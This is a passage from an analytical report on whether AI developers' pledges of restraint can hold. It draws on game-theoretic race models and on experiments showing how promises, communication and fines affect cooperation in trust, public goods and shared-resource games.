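The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains each month before its rival finds out, and the bottom is how much its monthly payoff falls once the rival does. With the original payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, restraint holds with a lag of six months, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but fails at seven, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48.

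The longest lag that restraint can survive changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Value that *d*ᵏ must reach | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *d* = 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| Next month counts for more (*d* = 0.95) | 0.50 | 13 months |
| Next month counts for less (*d* = 0.8) | 0.50 | 3 months |
| Racing alone pays more (*T* = 9) | 0.75 | 2 months |
| The cheater gets 2 a month after discovery | 0.67 | 3 months |

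The last row matters because a firm that races in secret keeps the lead it has built even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh examined this in a version of their model in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At low risk, no detection lag is short enough to keep both firms pacing. At intermediate risk, a firm gains by cheating if the lag is longer than a certain maximum. At high risk, both firms can keep pacing however long the lag, because neither would gain by racing, even in secret. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection cannot by itself stop a race that has already begun.

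In practice, *k* should also include the time rivals need to respond. If a company hides a training run for four months, and its rival then needs three months to restart its own, the first company trains alone for seven months. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the time to detection but not the time the rival needs to restart.

Aumann's objection applies to repeated games too. Farrell and Rabin considered two firms that might agree to restrict output and to abandon the agreement if either cheated. A firm that planned to cheat would still want the other to accept, because it would profit until the other reacted. They noted that the offer would be credible if the punishment left a cheater sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. The grim trigger above does not meet this condition, because a caught cheater gets 1 a month, the same as if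 both had always raced, and keeps what it gained before discovery.

### What breaks the calculation

A decisive prize for finishing first can make cheating the better choice even when the lag is short. With the original payoffs and a six-month lag, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth about 28.7. Now suppose cheating also brings a 5 percent chance of an extra prize worth 30, the same as keeping the promise. That chance adds 1.5 to the value of cheating, raising it to about 30.2, slightly more than the value of keeping the promise. An executive who thinks the first company to automate AI research will dominate the industry may estimate that both the chance and the prize are much larger.

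The prize may also be the main reason for racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of excessive speed, which are that labs compete for a prize that depends on being fast and that each lab counts only its own share of the harm it risks. Removing the competition for the prize lowered the probability of catastrophe in the model to 12 percent. Keeping the competition but making each lab count all of the harm left the probability at 33 percent. These figures depend on an assumption about how intensely three labs would race, but they suggest that a pledge does more good if it reduces the winner's prize than if it only makes labs more conscious of the danger.

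In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can also fail because the pledge has a known end date. Suppose everyone knows it will expire in December. Neither developer can punish the other after that, so both race in December. Since they will race then whatever happens in November, neither has anything to lose by cheating in November. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so on this logic restraint never starts. In an assurance game, restraint can survive a known end date, because holding back is the better choice even in the last month if the rival also holds back.

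An uncertain ending undermines restraint less. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the race will end, and 0.9 reflects only impatience, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.855 and the longest lag falls from six months to four. But many AI races have something like a finish line. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an early model of a race over repeated rounds, in which developers need a set number of steps to reach supremacy in a field, and safe development is slower and costs more. The closer developers think they are to the last step, the less the threat of later retaliation can restrain them.

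A rival outside the pledge reduces the value of keeping it. Suppose that two companies hold back while a third, such as a Chinese developer outside the 2026 pledges, takes some of their customers. If the payoff from restraint falls from 3 to 2 as a result, *d*ᵏ must reach 0.75, and the longest lag falls to two months. If the payoff falls to 1, the companies earn no more by restraint than by racing, and any gain from cheating is enough to end the restraint. The outsider can have this effect without being ahead, as long as it takes enough customers from the companies that signed.

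More competitors can also make companies race even when they expect to lose by it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms in their model expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise, could improve matters in some circumstances. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the share devoted to research rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three, and reaches the model's upper limit of 95 percent with four or five.

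### When knowing more about rivals adds danger

Under the detection-lag formula, information helps because companies that find cheating sooner can respond sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents one of the first formal models of an AI race, gives a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

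Take two teams with *e* = 1, so that each thinks losing as bad as a disaster, and *μ* = 2. The risk depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the probability of disaster is zero. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the gain.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A weak team therefore takes large risks, but it wins only if the other is weaker still. The probability of disaster is 1/3.
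- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 it accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, because with any more safety its rival would find it worthwhile to compete. The overall probability of disaster is 5/12.

More information raises the danger here because close rivals learn that they are close. With other values, it can lower the danger. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, so that the teams are less hostile and cutting safety matters more than skill, the probability of disaster is about 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's. But in every case, Armstrong and colleagues found it safest for teams to know no one's capability, even their own, which is hardly possible for companies that test their own models.

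They also assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck, so that a team with a small lead might still lose. In their model, public information has two opposing effects. Rivals that learn they are close cut safety to win, while rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. Public information was more dangerous than private information only when a small lead was very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it made the race safer. They cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

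Both models concern information about how capable rivals are, but companies that make a pledge need to know whether their rivals are keeping it. An evaluator could sometimes confirm this without revealing a company's capabilities, for example by verifying that it has started no new training run. This is harder with a threshold pledge, because reporting that a company has reached the threshold also reveals how advanced it is.

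Even prompt news about compliance can make restraint less likely. *Racing to Ruin* models firms for which stopping is permanent and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse at first, because each firm can wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then see it and follow almost immediately.

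## Estimate what a promise adds when two parties deal once

The detection-lag calculation assumes that a developer keeps its word only when it benefits from doing so. Many people keep promises they would gain by breaking, even promises to strangers. Economists have measured how often in anonymous games that each pair plays only once, so that neither retaliation nor reputation gives players a reason to keep their word. Promises had almost no effect in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. They do more in a *trust game*, in which one player must decide whether to rely on the other.

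### A promise that nobody can check

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in Santa Barbara play such a game for money. Player A can opt out, which gives each player $5, or rely on player B. If A relies on B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for A, who then gets $12 unless the die shows a 1.

If B rolls, A gets $10 on average, so both players do better than if A had opted out. But B earns $4 more by not rolling. A selfish B would never roll, and an A who expected this would opt out.

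The die also hides B's choice. If A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B took the money or rolled a 1. Economists call this *hidden action*. It is common in business, where a client often can't tell a careless contractor from an unlucky one.

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game either without messages, with a handwritten message from B to A, or with one from A to B. Players could write whatever they liked. In some sessions, opting out paid $7 instead of $5, which made relying on B less attractive.

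| Payoff from opting out | Messages | A relied on B | B chose to roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | From B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | From A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | From B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B, the player who would face the temptation, made B players more likely to roll, by 22 percentage points with the $5 option and 24 with the $7 option. Messages from A had no significant effect, so contact alone was not enough to improve cooperation.

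About half of the B players who could write promised to roll. Of those who promised, 79 percent rolled, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already intend to cooperate are more likely to say so. The rise of 22 to 24 points is a safer estimate, since it comes from comparing everyone who could write with everyone who could not.

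Promises may make trust more common without making it profitable. If *p* is the probability that B will roll, trusting B earns A an average of 10*p* dollars. With the $5 option, A gains by trusting B when *p* is above 0.5. Messages raised the rate from 0.44 to 0.67, which made trust profitable on average. With the $7 option, *p* must be above 0.7, and messages raised the rate only to 0.49. An A who trusted every B would still have earned less on average than by taking the $7. An A who trusted only those who promised would have earned more, because 83 percent of them kept their word.

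### Guilt as a reason to keep a promise

Charness and Dufwenberg explained these results by guilt aversion. On their account, guilt grows with how much the other person expected. Let *t* be B's belief about how likely A thinks B is to roll, and let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt. If *t* is 0.5, B believes that A expects to receive $5 on average. By not rolling, B disappoints A by that amount and feels guilt equivalent to losing 5*g* dollars. In general the guilt is 10*gt*, so B rolls when

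14 − 10*gt* < 10,

or when *gt* is greater than 0.4. At *t* = 0.5, *g* must exceed 0.8. At *t* = 0.8, it need only exceed 0.5. Someone whose sensitivity is 0.6 would therefore disappoint a doubtful partner but not a trusting one.

A promise can work by raising expectations. If A believes B's promise, and B knows this, then B has more reason to feel guilty about breaking it. That makes B more likely to keep it, which justifies A's belief.

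To test this explanation, Charness and Dufwenberg asked A players to guess how many B players would roll, asked B players to guess what A players had guessed, and paid for accurate guesses. With the $5 option, B players' average guess rose from 46 to 64 percent when B could send messages. According to the formula, this lowers the sensitivity needed for cooperation from 0.87 to 0.63. Among B players who could send messages, those who rolled guessed 73 percent on average, and those who did not roll guessed 45 percent.

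These figures fit guilt aversion, but they do not prove that beliefs caused the choices. B players who had decided to roll may have assumed that A would expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule this out.

B may also dislike breaking a promise whatever A expects. If breaking it feels as bad as losing *X* dollars, B will keep it whenever *X* is greater than 4, and *t* has no effect. Executives who mainly want to avoid disappointing people will feel freer to break a pledge of restraint after warning everyone that they might, but a warning will not release executives who care about their word for its own sake. Charness and Dufwenberg gave poker as an example of people deceiving each other without guilt because nobody expects honesty. If the guilt explanation is right, companies could also break promises without guilt in an industry whose promises nobody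 believes.

### Whose promise was it?

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners. Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, chatted by computer, and then one student in each pair was randomly picked to choose between taking €14 and rolling the die. Most had promised to roll if picked. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner, who had chatted with somebody else. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched.

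A new partner who had received a promise therefore had as much reason to expect cooperation as the old one. Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 percent for a new partner who held another player's promise. Their beliefs about what the two partners expected did not differ significantly, so if only expectations mattered, they would have treated both alike. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word and that changed expectations could not explain the effect of promises.

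Ederer and Stremitzer (2014), in *Promises and Expectations*, replied that people may care about others' expectations only when they have raised those expectations themselves. A chooser who meets a stranger is not responsible for what someone else told that stranger. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore changed what partners expected while keeping each promiser with the partner who had received the promise.

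They explained the design with a merchant who promises to ship goods through a canal that may turn out to be closed. In their experiment, with 280 students in Los Angeles, one player could promise money to another, who then decided whether to continue. Chance then set the probability that the first player would be able to pay at either five in six or one in six. A player who could pay could give up to $12, at a personal cost of up to $4. A recipient who fully trusted the promise could therefore expect an average of $10 at the higher probability and $2 at the lower one, even though the promise was the same.

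Players who had promised gave $7.08 on average when payment had been likely and $6.48 when it had been unlikely. This difference was statistically significant, but there was no significant difference among players who had made no promise. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that expectations matter when the promiser has created them. They noted that this could also explain a negative result by Ellingsen and colleagues, whose experiment told players what their partners expected but involved no promises.

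However, a fivefold difference in what a trusting recipient could expect changed the payment by only 60 cents. The players also made a decision for each case, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Expectations therefore seem to be one reason for keeping a promise, but not the main one in this experiment.

In *Promises and partner-switch* (2023), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa applied Vanberg's method to the original trust game with 226 students in Rome. Here only B could send a message, and both players knew from the start that A would have to trust B. The table gives the percentage of players who rolled after promising to do so.

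| Partner at the time of the choice | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 74% |
| A new partner with another player's promise | 54% | 70% |
| A new partner with no promise | 52% | 59% |

The players in Rome treated another player's promise almost like their own, which supports the guilt explanation and contradicts Vanberg's result. This behavior also goes beyond what Ederer and Stremitzer's theory predicts, because the players responded to expectations they had not created. But players who had made no promise did not roll more often for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else.

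Di Bartolomeo and colleagues speculated, after seeing the results, that the two experiments had tested different kinds of promise. In Jena, the players exchanged promises before either knew who would have to keep one, whereas in Rome the promises were one-sided. The Jena exchange resembles an informal agreement, and people may feel bound by an agreement to the particular person they made it with. This difference would explain how both experiments could be right.

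The experiments support both motives but don't settle how much each contributes. Expectations appear to matter most in the Roman experiment, and the promiser's own commitment appears to matter most in the Jena experiment. A company's unilateral pledge looks more like the Roman promises, while an agreement among several developers looks more like the exchange in Jena. An agreement may therefore hold better if the people who made it are still dealing with each other when they have to keep it.

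### Promises that cost nothing to choose

The wording of the promises also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) repeated their trust game with the $5 option but replaced free writing with two prepared sheets. One sheet read "I promise to choose Roll" and the other was blank. B only had to put one in an envelope.

With the prepared sheets, 85 percent of B players promised to roll, compared with 57 percent of those who wrote their own messages. But A relied on B and B rolled in only 29 percent of pairs using prepared sheets, compared with 50 percent when B players wrote their own messages and an expected 25 percent without messages. A relied on B after 56 percent of prepared promises and 92 percent of those B players wrote themselves.

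A players trusted the prepared promises less than they should have. B players kept 61 percent of these promises, enough to make relying on them profitable on average when opting out paid $5. They kept 75 percent of the handwritten promises, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prepared promises mainly failed to persuade A players, who may have seen little effort or sincerity in a sheet that almost everyone used. The instructions for the prepared sheets also stated that the promise was not binding, which the earlier written instructions had not done, and this may explain part of the difference between prepared and handwritten promises.

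Standard wording is not always useless, since simple messages worked well in Charness's assurance game.

People who volunteer a promise may also differ from those who do not. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that players who wrote a promise were more trustworthy even when it never reached the other player. But average cooperation was no lower in another version that allowed messages without promises. The players who promised seem to have been more cooperative already, rather than becoming so by promising.

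The results from Rome also suggest that people who make promises are more cooperative in general. When paired with a new partner who had received no promise, 59 percent of the players who had made a promise rolled, compared with 39 percent of those who had not. In Jena, however, the figures were 52 and 56 percent, so promisers there were no more cooperative in general. If promises mainly reveal who is trustworthy, observers can learn something from a voluntary pledge but would learn much less if a government or industry body pressed every company to sign it.

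### A failed replication

Players might also keep their promises because the experimenter can see what they do. Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013), in *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation*, tested this with a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters cannot link a choice to a person. An earlier draft, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* (2011), compared double-blind results with those of Charness and Dufwenberg and found no statistical difference. It concluded that people kept promises for internal reasons, not because an outsider was watching.

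Deck and colleagues ran their own new comparison groups and found no evidence that messages increased cooperation, under either the double-blind procedure or the ordinary one. Their published article therefore does not support the conclusion that the effect of messages survives anonymity.

This makes the original estimate less secure, but other results support it. In Vanberg's separate sessions without partner switching, players rolled 51 percent of the time without communication and 74 percent with it. This 23-point rise is almost the same as in Santa Barbara, although these players could answer each other's messages. A cautious estimate for this kind of game is therefore between no effect and a rise of about 25 points.

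### Promises for large prizes

The students in these experiments gave up a few dollars or euros by keeping their word. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, the last two contestants played for an average of more than $20,000. They talked, and then each secretly chose to split or steal. If both chose to split, they shared the money. If only one chose to steal, that person took it all, and if both chose to steal, neither got anything.

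This is a slightly milder form of the prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal.

van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, found surprisingly high cooperation for prizes that most people would consider substantial but that looked tiny beside the other sums on the show. They called this the "big peanuts" effect. It suggests that people judge the cost of keeping a promise partly by comparison. To a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a delay costing tens of millions may look like peanuts. But if its executives compare the delay with the prize for reaching superintelligence first, they are thinking about a far larger sum, and the same effect offers no comfort.

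Contestants also responded to how their opponent had treated them earlier in the show. But *Split or Steal?* reports little support for conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate more when one expects the other player to cooperate. On *Golden Balls*, a contestant who expects the other to split can also expect to win the whole prize by stealing. A rival's credible promise may therefore not be enough to make a developer hold back.

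The contestants talked before choosing, so the show also provides evidence about whether a promise's wording predicts cooperation. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, classified statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I will split if you do" adds a condition, and "I want us both to go home happy" only implies a choice. Contestants who used conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

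The explanation in *Malleable Lies* is that people who plan to steal dislike telling an outright lie. They prefer a *malleable* statement, one they can later interpret as true. A contestant who stole after saying "I want us both to go home happy" could still claim to have wanted that. The paper concludes that malleability is a good criterion for judging the credibility of cheap talk.

Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing is malleable in this sense, because the company could consider a pause, decide against it and still have told the truth. A conditional pledge ("if you do") mainly gave contestants an excuse, because they chose simultaneously and neither could check the condition before acting. But a developer can sometimes see what its rivals do before it acts. A promise to train no model above a stated size while two named rivals refrain is conditional but leaves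 little room for reinterpretation, whereas one that depends on "clear evidence", as judged by the company itself, leaves much more.

The contestants also chose their own words, so the more explicit language may have come from people who already planned to split. Making a reluctant company use such language might not make it more honest, though it would make a breach easier to recognise.

### How an AI pledge compares

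A developer that pledges restraint resembles player B because it may gain most by breaking the pledge after others have relied on it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the developer resumed training because the evidence had changed or because it no longer wanted to wait, much as A cannot tell a selfish choice from an unlucky roll.

Someone who takes a job at a company because of its safety pledge is in A's position, as is a legislator who puts off regulation because the industry has promised to restrain itself. Both give something up before they know whether the company or industry will keep its promise. Rival developers, however, must each decide whether to hold back while facing the same temptation. The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma are better guides to their choices, and Charness's results for those two games were almost opposite. The 22 to 24 points from Santa Barbara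 should not be applied to promises between rivals.

Executives also decide for an organisation, and it is uncertain whether organisations keep promises as individuals do. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise is a little like a player in a partner-switching experiment who meets someone who was promised something by another player. In the Rome experiment, such players usually did what the promise had led their new partner to expect, but in the Jena experiment the other player's promise made almost no difference. But the successor represents the same company as the predecessor, which may create an obligation that neither experiment could measure.

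The players could not amend their promises before acting, but AI companies can. Suppose an executive has a guilt sensitivity of 0.6 and the same payoffs as B, so breaking a pledge brings a gain of 4. If employees think there is an 80 percent chance that the company will keep the pledge, the guilt from breaking it is 4.8, which outweighs the gain. If the company first announces that it may revise the pledge, and employees lower their estimate to 50 percent, the guilt falls to 3 and the executive breaks the pledge. An executive who cares about keeping promises for their own sake might still keep it, unless the revision makes the new conduct seem consistent with the promise.

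A company that signs a common text gives observers less information than one that volunteers a specific pledge in its own words. The sixteen signatories at Seoul were closer to the players with prepared sheets, although they could negotiate the text and had to publish frameworks afterwards. Their promises were also public, whereas the student experiments removed concern for reputation to isolate the effect of a promise. The experiments may therefore understate how often a company would keep a promise.

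An employee or a legislator can still make a rough calculation. Suppose a legislator thinks that, without any promise, a company has a 45 percent chance of maintaining costly safeguards. If the experimental range carries over to companies, a voluntary, specific promise might leave that chance unchanged or raise it to as much as 70 percent. If waiting is worthwhile only above 50 percent, the promise could justify delaying regulation. If the alternative to waiting is good enough to push that threshold above 70 percent, even the most favourable estimate does not justify a delay.

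## Estimate what promises add in groups that meet repeatedly

The leading AI developers are few and deal with one another year after year, so they resemble farmers who share a forest more than strangers who play a game once. Many experiments have put people in small groups that interact repeatedly and let them talk before they decide. The players can usually discuss whatever they like, so these experiments measure the effect of communication as a whole, not of promises alone.

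Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 results from this research and found that communication had a large positive effect on cooperation, *d* = 1.01. Here *d* is the difference between the average with communication and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. Suppose players who cannot talk contribute $5 out of $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3. A *d* of 1.01 then means that players who can talk contribute about $8 on average. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21, or about $8.60 in this example) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46, or about $6.40).

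Most pledges of restraint reach rivals in writing, so the lower figure is the better starting point for them. Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups. Whether people talked only before a repeated game or also during it made no significant difference.

*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) used six decades of experiments to examine nine features of social dilemmas. Communication and sanctions, meaning rewards or punishments for what people do, raised cooperation the most. Balliet worked on both analyses, and they probably share many of the older experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Jin and colleagues also found that people cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, so payoffs still matter even when people can communicate.

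They found inconsistent evidence that group size affects cooperation. This is compatible with Balliet's result, which is about how much talking helps in groups of different sizes. But it gives some reason to doubt the theoretical models in which each additional competitor makes an AI race much worse.

### Eight players and a shared resource

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) examines whether people can keep agreements about a shared resource when no outsider enforces them. The "sword" is a way to punish people who break an agreement. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the game used in the study and its results in more detail.

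Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens in every round. They can put tokens into a shared resource, such as a fishery, or into an alternative that pays a fixed return. Tokens in the resource earn more at first, but each one lowers the return on all the others.

Let *X* be the total number of tokens in the resource. In suitable units, the group earns *X*(72 − *X*) more than it would have from the alternative. This gain is largest when *X* is 36, at 36 × 36 = 1,296. A player who puts in *x* tokens receives *x*(72 − *X*) of it. If all eight players maximise their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens. *X* is then 64 and the gain is 64 × 8 = 512, about 39 percent of the maximum.

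Larger endowments make cheating more tempting and more harmful. If the players agree to stop at 36 tokens, an average of 4.5 each, someone who keeps the agreement gains 4.5 × 36 = 162. A cheater with 10 tokens can gain 305 by putting them all in, which reduces each honest player's gain to 137. A cheater with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, which brings a gain of 410 and reduces each honest player's gain to 92.

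In some sessions the players could discuss the game face to face, either once or before every round. They then decided anonymously, and the experimenters did not enforce any agreements. The table shows how much of the possible gain the groups achieved.

| Tokens per player | Communication | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 34% |
| 10 | Before every round | 99% |
| 25 | None | 21% |
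| 25 | Once | 55% |
| 25 | Before every round | 73% |

With 10 tokens, repeated discussion almost solved the problem. With 25, it still helped a great deal, but players broke their agreements 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent after a single discussion. Ostrom compared the 10-token version to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the 25-token version to farmers using chain saws. A developer whose models speed up its own research is closer to the farmer with a chain saw, because it can gain more from breaking an agreement before its rivals respond.

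Balliet found no general advantage in talking during a game as well as before it, but these results suggest that further meetings help when the temptation to cheat is strong. Players could see from the total that someone had cheated, though not who, and the next meeting gave them a chance to complain about it. They also valued the meetings. Groups that could talk only if enough members paid for it still achieved about 80 percent of the possible gain, compared with 34 percent without communication.

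### Conversation, chat and bare numbers

AI companies can communicate in different ways, from private meetings to a figure in a policy document. *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) compared three forms of communication among students at Brown University.

The students played a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each had 10 experimental dollars per round and could keep them or put them into a group account. As in the earlier example of four companies paying for safety, every dollar in the account paid 40 cents to each member. Each earned $16 in a round if everyone contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed anything.

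Some groups talked face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous online chat room before the first, fourth and seventh rounds. Before every round, a third set could only announce possible contributions as numbers and revise them in response to one another. Bochet and colleagues ran each version with and without fines, which let a player pay 25 cents to reduce another player's earnings by a dollar.

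| Communication | Average contribution, no fines | Share of possible gain, no fines | Average contribution, with fines | Share of possible gain, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.75 | 48% | $6.93 | 42% |
| Numbers only | $4.68 | 48% | $6.72 | 41% |
| Chat room | $8.14 | 81% | $9.59 | 82% |
| Face to face | $9.62 | 96% | $9.77 | 96% |

Announcing numbers had no overall effect, even when players had ten opportunities. Some groups used the numbers honestly and cooperated well. In others, players announced high contributions to encourage the rest and then gave little, and these groups did worse than the least successful groups that had no communication. The instructions called the numbers "possible assignments", which may have made misleading announcements feel less like lies.

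The chat room worked much better than Balliet's average for written messages would suggest. About a quarter of the relevant messages discussed strategy, and most of the others expressed commitment or encouraged the team. The students also sat in the same room, and knowing that their partners were real people nearby may have helped. Companies that publish safety policies without discussing them with rivals get little of this exchange.

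But contributions in the chat groups fell just before each new chat and recovered afterwards. Bochet and colleagues suspected that some players cheated then because they expected to repair the damage in the next chat. One player gave nothing in the round before a chat and then begged the others to believe it was a typing error. A company might likewise break a pledge shortly before a summit, expecting to negotiate a fresh start there.

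Face-to-face agreements mostly held even in the final round, when nobody could retaliate later. Of the 32 players who had met in person and could not fine one another, 25 still contributed everything. The average contribution was $7.81, compared with $1.94 in groups without communication. Cooperation that rests on threats can collapse in the final round. Bochet and colleagues described another experiment in which groups could expel members by majority vote. Contributions approached 100 percent while the threat lasted and fell to about 30 percent in the last round. The argument that a pledge with a known end date must unravel from the end is therefore too pessimistic for agreements made in person.

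The evidence on simple pledges made without free discussion is mixed. *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2023) reviews an experiment by Chen and Komorita in which binding pledges helped but non-binding ones did not. In a later experiment, Koessler, Page and Dulleck let players pledge 75 percent of their money. Many made the non-binding pledge, which worked as well as the binding one. A clear, shared target may have helped, because players did not have to guess what counted as a fair contribution.

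### When fines help

Promises among AI developers might hold better if the companies could penalise breaches themselves. Ostrom and colleagues tested this idea in a game where players, identified only by number, could see how many tokens each of the others had used. After each round, players could pay a fee to fine anyone they chose.

Fines without discussion left groups worse off. In the 25-token game, they raised the groups' share of the possible gain from 21 to 37 percent, but players fined one another so often that only 9 percent remained after fees and fines. When players also had one discussion, the share was 85 percent before fees and fines and 67 percent after, compared with 55 percent for one discussion without fines.

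Groups that discussed the problem and then voted to adopt fines did best. They achieved 93 percent of the possible gain, or 90 percent after costs, and their members broke agreements only 4 percent of the time. These groups chose the fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. But players who have agreed on a rule also know what a fine is for, and they seldom need to impose one.

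Bochet and colleagues found less benefit from fines. Fines alone raised contributions but not earnings. About a fifth of the punishment fell on players who had contributed more than their group's average, sometimes as revenge, and high contributors who had been fined tended to give less afterwards. Adding fines to face-to-face talk changed little, because contributions were already close to the maximum. In the chat groups, fines raised contributions from $8.14 to $9.59, mainly by preventing the declines before each discussion and in the last round, but earnings hardly changed.

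*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an even less favourable result for fines in another shared-resource experiment. Fines increased neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not the players could make informal agreements. The agreements helped significantly. Together, the experiments support adding a penalty to an agreement when the temptation to cheat is strong and the parties seldom meet, but not using penalties instead of an agreement.

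AI companies would also find it hard to copy these fines. Players in the experiments got free, accurate information about what each person had done, and a fine hurt only its target and the person who paid to impose it. A developer's most obvious response to a rival's breach is to start racing too, which also harms the companies that kept their word.

### Why talking works

Hoenow and Pourviseh reviewed three explanations for the effect of discussion, which may help people understand the problem, make them feel closer to one another, or let them agree on what to do and promise to do it. Bochet and colleagues suggested that discussion may also help people judge who will cooperate. Each explanation would favour a different kind of contact between AI companies.

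Knowing that cooperation would benefit everyone does not seem to be enough to produce it. Ostrom described an experiment in which Moir told the players of a shared-resource game which joint strategy would earn the most. Their behaviour changed in the next round only. Isaac, McCue and Plott gave similar information in a public goods game and found no effect. Explaining to executives that everyone would gain from a slower race may therefore achieve little unless they also make an agreement.

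Hoenow and Pourviseh tested how social contact affects cooperation among 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Some groups discussed an unrelated subject before they learned about the public goods game, some discussed the game, and some did not talk. Unrelated conversation raised cooperation, but discussing the game raised it more. Both kinds of conversation helped mainly among people who were not already close. If the same is true of executives, meetings would help most between companies whose leaders hardly know one another.

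The villagers understood the game better after discussing it, but their better understanding did not explain why they cooperated more. They also did not expect much more of one another after the discussion. Hoenow and Pourviseh thought the villagers might have felt bound by their commitments, whatever they expected the others to do.

A review by Sally, cited by Bochet and colleagues, found that communication had a stronger effect when experimenters suggested that players could make promises. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, found that promising mattered when everyone in the group promised. If the same holds for AI companies, a single refusal could weaken all the other companies' promises, so the last company to sign would be much more important than its size suggests. But as in the two-person games, cooperative people may simply be more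 willing to promise.

Cooperation can increase without an exchange of promises. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds. In some groups, one randomly chosen member could send a written message to the other three, who could not reply. Contributions rose substantially, and the median group contributed the maximum. A single message before the first round had a lasting effect, and messages also raised contributions in a game that people played only once.

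Koukoumelis and colleagues suggested that the sender might point out what everyone could gain, or prompt the others to follow a cooperative rule they already accepted. An executive's public call for restraint could work the same way. But the sender in the experiment was an ordinary group member with no lead to protect. Rivals may suspect that an executive who calls for slower development is trying to preserve a lead.

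### What a record of kept promises adds

If talking helps people judge one another, evidence of past behaviour should make a pledge more effective. Goeschl and Soldà tested this online with 795 participants. They first had people play a version of Charness and Dufwenberg's two-person trust game and recorded who kept and who broke a promise to cooperate. They then grouped one of these promisers with two people who had not played the first game with that person.

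The three players shared a fund of 60 tokens for five rounds. In each round, all three announced how many tokens they intended to take, up to 20, and then took as many as they liked. Each token paid 10 cents to the player who took it, or 5 cents to each of the three players if it stayed in the fund. They would earn $3 each if they all took nothing and $2 each if they all took as many as they could.

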